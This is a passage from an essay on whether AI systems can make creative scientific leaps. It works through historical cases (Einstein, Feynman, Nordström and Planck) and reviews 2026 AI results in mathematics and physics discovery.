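Premise 4 depends on where one starts. Gauss's law can be a premise used to derive Coulomb's law or a consequence of it, and the same is true of the equations of general relativity, which can be a starting point or a result. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarise a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached these equations by another route. Feynman began with special relativity and quantum theory and assumed that a massless particle of a certain kind carries gravity. The rest of the derivation is mostly deduction and doesn't need Einstein's thought experiments about falling lifts. Einstein's jump was therefore not the only way to reach the equations, but quantum theory in this form did not exist in 1911, and someone still had to choose the particle.

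*The Coherence Principle* (2026) offers another reply, which is to count a theory's agreement with already secure principles as evidence for it, even before any decisive test. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which breaks at least two principles of special relativity, while general relativity breaks none. In 1915, this rule would have favoured general relativity, but it would have strongly disfavoured the theory if the physics of 1900 had been the standard.

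The principle can compare theories only after someone has written them down, and here it would not have narrowed them to one. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory of gravity, simpler than Einstein's, that also agreed with special relativity and with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. It predicted that the Sun does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit turns slightly the wrong way, so observations were needed to rule it out.

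Balani and Panda attack premise 5 with the case of Max Planck. In classical physics, every mode of vibration of the radiation in a hot cavity has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no limit to the number of high-frequency modes, so the total energy would be infinite. In 1900 Planck assumed that energy comes in units of hν, which changes the average to

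hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

When hν is a tenth of kT, the average energy of an oscillator is 0.95 kT, close to the classical value. When hν is ten times kT, it is only 0.00045 kT, so the high frequencies contribute almost nothing. Planck did not have to imagine being anywhere to take this step, so if it was a jump, jumps do not require a body or senses.

Balani and Panda also propose that a system will give up a rule only if being wrong has bad physical consequences for it, and that a language model with fixed parameters faces none. This part is less convincing. Planck had precise measurements of the radiation, though they write that he had no dataset to compress. He found a formula that fitted the measurements in October 1900 and introduced the energy units two months later to derive it, so much of his discovery came from induction. A simple program could also flag an infinite energy as a contradiction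 without facing any physical consequences.

Luciano Floridi and colleagues, whom Balani and Panda also discuss, argue that language models only appear to perform abduction, because their training text already contains the explanations that people have invented. This objection is hard to refute when a model succeeds by giving a familiar kind of explanation. That is why researchers use old texts and invented worlds, where a good explanation would be harder to dismiss as a memory.

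### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In May 2026 an OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Soon afterwards Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The counterexample was opaque at first, but mathematicians then worked out what it meant geometrically and generalised it, which is an encouraging precedent for turning a machine's result into something people can understand. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, take both results as evidence against any basic limit on AI's creativity.

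Zahavy accepts that models can deduce, so a proof from accepted axioms does not contradict him. The counterexample is harder to reconcile with his view. He defines abduction as finding a case, or a new rule, that would explain a surprising result. When Le Verrier inferred Neptune from the motion of Uranus, he kept Newton's rule and found a new case. Looking for a counterexample is similar, since the rules of algebra are fixed and the task is to find an object that gives the desired result. The models of 2026 can evidently do this at a very high level. But general relativity was a new rule, and these mathematical results do not show whether a model could propose one.

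Physics also lacks a quick test of whether a new rule is right. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its axioms, but it cannot detect that the axioms are wrong for our universe. Shalyt and colleagues think that new ideas are easy to produce but that it is hard to judge which of them deserve years of work. They add that developers train language models towards answers that sound right to most experts, whereas a revolutionary theory sounds wrong to those experts at first. Their proposed remedy is a system that adopts temporary axioms, derives the consequences, and revises the axioms when it meets a contradiction. In the Science and Technology Daily article, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls the Erdős result a real conceptual advance but notes that it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

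### Derivations and laws in physics

Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, rejects the common conclusion from the mathematical results that physics is next. The record in physics so far supports some caution. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and they find AI examples of only the first two.

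None of their examples of new equations is a law that a language model found in measurements of nature. Language models have found compact formulas for scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely colliding particles are to fly apart in a given way, but these formulas follow from known theory, as do the answers to Raju's problems. Only the formula for dark matter came from data, and symbolic regression found it in a simulation.

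This may be due as much to physics as to AI. Perhaps few simple laws remain that anyone could test with present instruments. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing this with invented worlds and historical cut-offs. If a system can discover hidden laws in those settings but finds nothing new in the real world, the remaining laws may be too complex or too hard to test.

One line of work within known theory bears directly on simplified models. Particle physicists often have a theory that works at low energies and want to know what it approximates. They normally derive the simpler theory from a more complete one, but Shalyt and colleagues describe programs that search in the other direction, for theories that would reduce to the known one at low energies. Similarly, someone who had only Kepler's third law could list the theories that agree with it when the planets are very light. Newton's would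 be on the list, along with many others, and astronomers would still need observations to choose between them.
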